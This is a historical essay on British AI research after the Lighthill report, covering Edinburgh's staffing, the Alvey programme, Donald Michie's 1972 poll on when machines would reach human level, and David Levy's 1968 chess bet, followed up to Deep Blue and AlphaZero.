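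The other half of Michie's plan, a national project to equip British computers for AI, seems never to have been carried out. The histories by Howe and by Williams and colleagues mention no such project, and Edinburgh's best-known software of the period ran on the American machine.

That software is good evidence for Michie's argument about computers. Williams and colleagues credit the DEC-10 compiler with making widespread use of Prolog possible. Howe adds that Edinburgh's version strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government programme of the 1980s to develop computers for AI. Access to the right machine helped a small British group do internationally important work. But British AI lacked software, and after 1973 it was also short of staff.

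### Who left Edinburgh

The university set up its own review under Norman Feather, which reported in 1974. It kept AI research but merged most of it into one Department of Artificial Intelligence. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff. That year Burstall and Gordon Plotkin left the department but stayed at the university, joining its computer scientists.

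In 1990 Michie described a far more serious loss, a "dispersion and mass exodus" in which the collapse of funding forced talented young researchers abroad. He gave no numbers, and the senior departures that Howe mentions do not fit the description well. Richard Gregory had left for Bristol in 1970, before Lighthill began his report, and Longuet-Higgins stayed in Britain. But Michie was writing mainly about younger researchers, whom Howe's short history does not follow. Howe confirms that the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI, which lasted about ten years.

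Lighthill gave a very different account of the same period in a letter of November 1982, which Agar found among his papers. He claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the atmosphere it created had allowed the university to make arrangements under which the main AI work went well while Michie moved to a marginal role. He blamed earlier difficulties in the department for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and noted that Michie had accepted early retirement that year.

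This is partly true. Howe agrees that quarrels among the senior staff had damaged the old department. He describes outstanding work in the new one, including Prolog, Alan Bundy's programs for solving mathematical problems, and computer-based learning for schoolchildren. The department also began teaching undergraduates. But good work by a few people does not show that the cuts helped them. A month before Lighthill's letter, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so loyalty to Michie is unlikely to explain his recommendation.

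### What the Alvey programme restored

Large-scale support returned in 1983, about six years after Michie's target date, with the Alvey programme, a government scheme that paid British companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. The programme was Britain's response to the Fifth Generation project, which Edinburgh's Prolog had helped to inspire. That version of Prolog was written for the computer Michie had asked for.

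According to Howe, the Edinburgh department used Alvey and related funding to grow from four academic staff to fifteen. In 1983 he launched an institute to help companies apply AI, which grew to about twenty technical staff and a turnover of nearly £1 million a year. This was the kind of economic activity that Michie had promised, although much of it came from expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow problem. Michie, who was no longer part of the department, helped to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983.

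Michie thought the Alvey programme had only partly undone the damage. Its officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which he took as a sign that Lighthill's judgement still had influence. He accepted that the programme had supported good work on planning and logic programming, but complained that the new label left little room for subjects such as machine learning.

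Edinburgh's experience partly supports him. Howe says the department's research grew in robotics, knowledge-based systems, mathematical reasoning and natural language. The growth in robotics means Alvey did restore some of what Lighthill had criticised. Machine learning, which later produced the models that write software from plain English, was not among the areas Howe lists.

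## When machines would match people: the 1972 poll and the chess wager

Michie's *Nature* article of 23 February 1973 gives other people's dates for human-level AI, taken from a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Michie warned that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the field's progress, so he could only record opinions.

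### What the respondents expected

The respondents estimated how many years away each of four developments was: a computer system with intelligence "at adult human level", significant industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to brain studies, and contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence. They also answered two other questions: whether success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life or cause it to atrophy, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs.

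Michie printed the estimates as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reprinted the results as a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, and Muehlhauser (2016) converted the table into percentages for a study of past AI forecasts. Asked when machines would reach adult human level, 27% of respondents said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counted 63 answers to this question, so the percentages correspond most closely to 17, 20 and 26 people, although 26 is 41% of 63 rather than 42%.

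These answers are less optimistic than the reputation of early AI would suggest. Grace pointed out that the median answer, fifty years, was further off than in almost every later survey, where it was usually thirty to forty. But respondents had only five answers to choose from, and someone who thought thirty-five years most likely may have rounded up to fifty. They also did not say how confident they were.

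### The meeting on Lake Como

Archival work by Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, makes it very likely that Michie ran the poll himself, a question that AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open. In June 1972 Michie brought together ten men, most of them AI researchers, at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. He gave each of them two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. According to Powell, he later distributed the same survey to the sixty-seven.

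Powell's account also makes it doubtful that the poll was a show of hands at a lecture. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) states that Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. His article grew out of lectures he gave there in November 1972, but he described the respondents only by nationality and profession.

The group at Lake Como listed serious dangers, including the loss of control over systems too complex to understand and the use of AI by "political megalomaniacs". They then signed a statement that the technology needed more time to develop, but did not commit to further work on the subject. Powell considers it disingenuous of them to claim that it was too early to speculate, because they had just spent several days speculating. She thinks worries about funding contributed to their caution. In April 1971 Michie had planned to discuss only threats,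 but by the time of the meeting, with Lighthill's report forthcoming, the agenda also included benefits.

Michie afterwards asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the subject. He also tried to organise a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time. In *Nature* he passed on the group's warning that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody fully understood or controlled. He suggested auditing programs and developing other programs to help people understand them.

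### Did Michie give a date of his own?

Michie did not forecast when machines would reach human-level intelligence in either the reply or the *Nature* article. The nearest he came was to remark that complete working models "at the most primitive level" seemed not very far off. In the next sentence he set aside the question of how long it would take to raise such models to near-human performance. He also mentioned that a ten-year research programme would be needed before a robot vehicle could explore Mars on its own, but he did not forecast when that programme would be finished.

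Michie published the poll's estimates without endorsing any of them, so the middle answer of fifty years should not be credited to him. Apart from his 1977 target for software, his clearest commitment to a date was a bet on chess.

### Scoring the poll

The poll took place in 1972, so the twenty-year answers fell due in 1992 and the fifty-year answers in 2022.

| Answer | People | Due | Position in December 2026 |
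|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 17 (27%) | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 20 (32%) | By 2022 | Wrong by most standards |
| More than 50 years | 26 (41%) | No end date | Still open |

In January 2015 Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong. By then only the first group had missed its date, which left 46 of the 63 answers, or 73%. Now that 2022 has passed, 26 remain, or 41%. These were all "more than fifty years", an answer that was harder to prove wrong than the others because only a machine that reached adult human level before the end of 2022 could have done it.

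No system in 1992 came close to "adult human level", so the first row of the table is not in doubt. The second row depends on the meaning of that phrase, which Michie did not define. It could mean being able to hold a conversation, do most people's jobs, or do everything an ordinary adult can, including physical work.

Michie's example in the article suggests a demanding standard. He did not count the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon as intelligent, because its programmers had prepared a routine for every likely situation. He wrote that going down to the tobacconist and back was a much harder task, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet.

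In 2026, language models can write programs and work through advanced mathematics that most adults could not attempt, but they still get some questions wrong that nearly everyone finds easy. Someone who judges AI by its best performances could say that the fifty-year group's forecast was only slightly early, while someone who requires an adult's all-round reliability would say that machines still do not match people.

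Later surveys avoided some of this trouble by defining the target. In polls from 2012 and 2013, AI experts estimated when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives their median dates as 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040, sixty-eight years after Michie's poll, for a 50% chance. The fifty-year answers to Michie's poll were predictions for 2022, so about a decade before that date the typical expert gave them only a 10% chance of being right.

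### Industrial benefits and the risk of a takeover

Michie plotted the estimates for industrial spin-off beside those for human-level intelligence, but did not discuss them in the text. The spin-off can reasonably be dated to the mid-1980s. Muehlhauser cites R1, an expert system that checked and completed customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986, fourteen years after the poll, it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. On this evidence, an estimate of five or ten years was too early and one of twenty was about right.

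About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success to enhance human culture. The takeover answers cannot be scored like the date forecasts, because the question had no deadline and a risk that has not come about may still have been large. But a large minority of specialists took the danger seriously in 1972, when the best programs could barely handle blocks on a table.

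### The wager with David Levy

Lighthill had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence against the field. Michie had already bet money on their improvement.

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, attended a workshop that Michie ran in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy at chess, and McCarthy replied that a program could beat Levy within ten years. Levy and Newborn (1982) describe in *The Levy Bet* how Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Michie took half of the bet.

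Levy gave more details in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year at the time, so the stake was more than half his salary. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and never wrote the terms down. Seymour Papert of MIT and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined for £250 each. In about 1974, as Levy remembered it, Michie telephoned and asked to double his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped to develop.

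The increase is the best evidence of what Michie believed. It came after Lighthill's report, with only about four years left, and he was betting on his own ability as well as the field's. Lighthill lists Levy among some fifty sources in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues. He may have taken some of his low opinion of chess programs from Levy, who was betting against them.

### How Levy won

The match took place in Toronto, against Chess 4.7, a program running on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. Like most chess programs then, it chose its moves by a method called minimax. Suppose the program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent's possible replies lead to positions that the program scores at +5 and –3. After B, they lead to +1 and +2. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so it compares –3 with +1 and plays B.

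If a program could follow every line to the end of the game, this method would give perfect play. A real program has to stop at what Michie's article calls the "lookahead horizon" and estimate the scores there. Michie noted that the method worked well in practice, but that nobody had formally justified using it with estimates.

Levy took advantage of the horizon. He checked that the program had no short tactical trick, then made quiet moves whose purpose would only become clear much later. This nearly failed in the first game, which he drew, but he won the next two easily. In the fourth he tried a sharp, unsound opening to see what would happen, and lost. He went back to his quiet style, won the fifth, and took the match by 3½ to 1½.

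Levy judged the program to be at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, or 3.8 out of five, so the result was close to what his estimate implied. The match began on 26 August and continued into September, slightly past the deadline. In a letter of February 1979, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, Levy reported that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had all paid promptly but Kozdrowicki had not paid.

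What Michie predicted did happen, but it took twenty-one years instead of the ten he had forecast. In 1989 he arranged another match for Levy in London, against a program called Deep Thought, and Levy lost all four games. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was further off. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

### From Deep Blue to programs that taught themselves

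McCarthy sent Levy a gracious letter with his cheque. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win, and all the real progress had come from brute force, the examination of enormous numbers of positions. His forecast was still wrong, since the bet was only about who would win. But his explanation also weakens Michie's defence of chess as a research subject. Michie had argued in his reply that chess would force researchers to combine problem-solving, recognition and learning in one program, and for a long time they made faster progress by concentrating on search.

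Progress still surprised some experts. A panel at a 1984 conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that programmers had refined with grandmasters' help. This fitted Lighthill's description of chess programs as combining a machine's speed with human intelligence fairly well.

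It did not fit AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no formula for scoring positions. It played millions of games against itself and used the results to train a neural network to estimate which moves were worth examining and who was likely to win. The network guided the search, which produced better games for the network to learn from. In a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

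Forty-four years after Michie's reply, this was the combination of recognition, learning and search that he had wanted chess to produce. His 1973 *Nature* article describes a small precedent, a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Michie thought the program had helped to discredit the idea that "you only get out what you put in".

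### Lighthill's forecasts

Lighthill also predicted that no general learning system with a large base of knowledge would appear before 2000, and he was right. The successful programs of the 1980s and 1990s, such as R1 and Deep Blue, were narrow. Systems that learn about almost any subject from large collections of text appeared only around 2020. His reasoning held up less well than his date, because he had expected programs to go on depending on heuristics supplied by people, and AlphaZero and the language models learned their own.

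Lighthill's other main forecast was that AI would break up within twenty-five years, or by about 1997. Some of this happened. Computational neuroscience became a separate subject, and many AI researchers gave up general problem-solving for specialised applications. But AI kept its own conferences, journals and departments, and in 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged AI, cognitive science and computer science into one School of Informatics. Since then the field's methods have become more unified, because researchers use similar neural networks for vision, language, games and chemistry.

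Lighthill also quoted from letters in which "able and respected scientists" raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge in the 1980s, and of machine intelligence beyond the human level by 2000. Both dates passed without such a machine. Lighthill did not name the writers, and there is no evidence that Michie was one of them.

The second forecast does resemble the published views of I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Michie at Bletchley Park. Good is on Lighthill's list, and Muehlhauser records that in 1970 Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. This makes him a plausible candidate but does not prove that he wrote the letter. Whoever the writers were, most of their colleagues did not share their views. In the poll Michie published two months before Lighthill's report came out, 46 of the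 63 respondents put even adult human level more than twenty years away.
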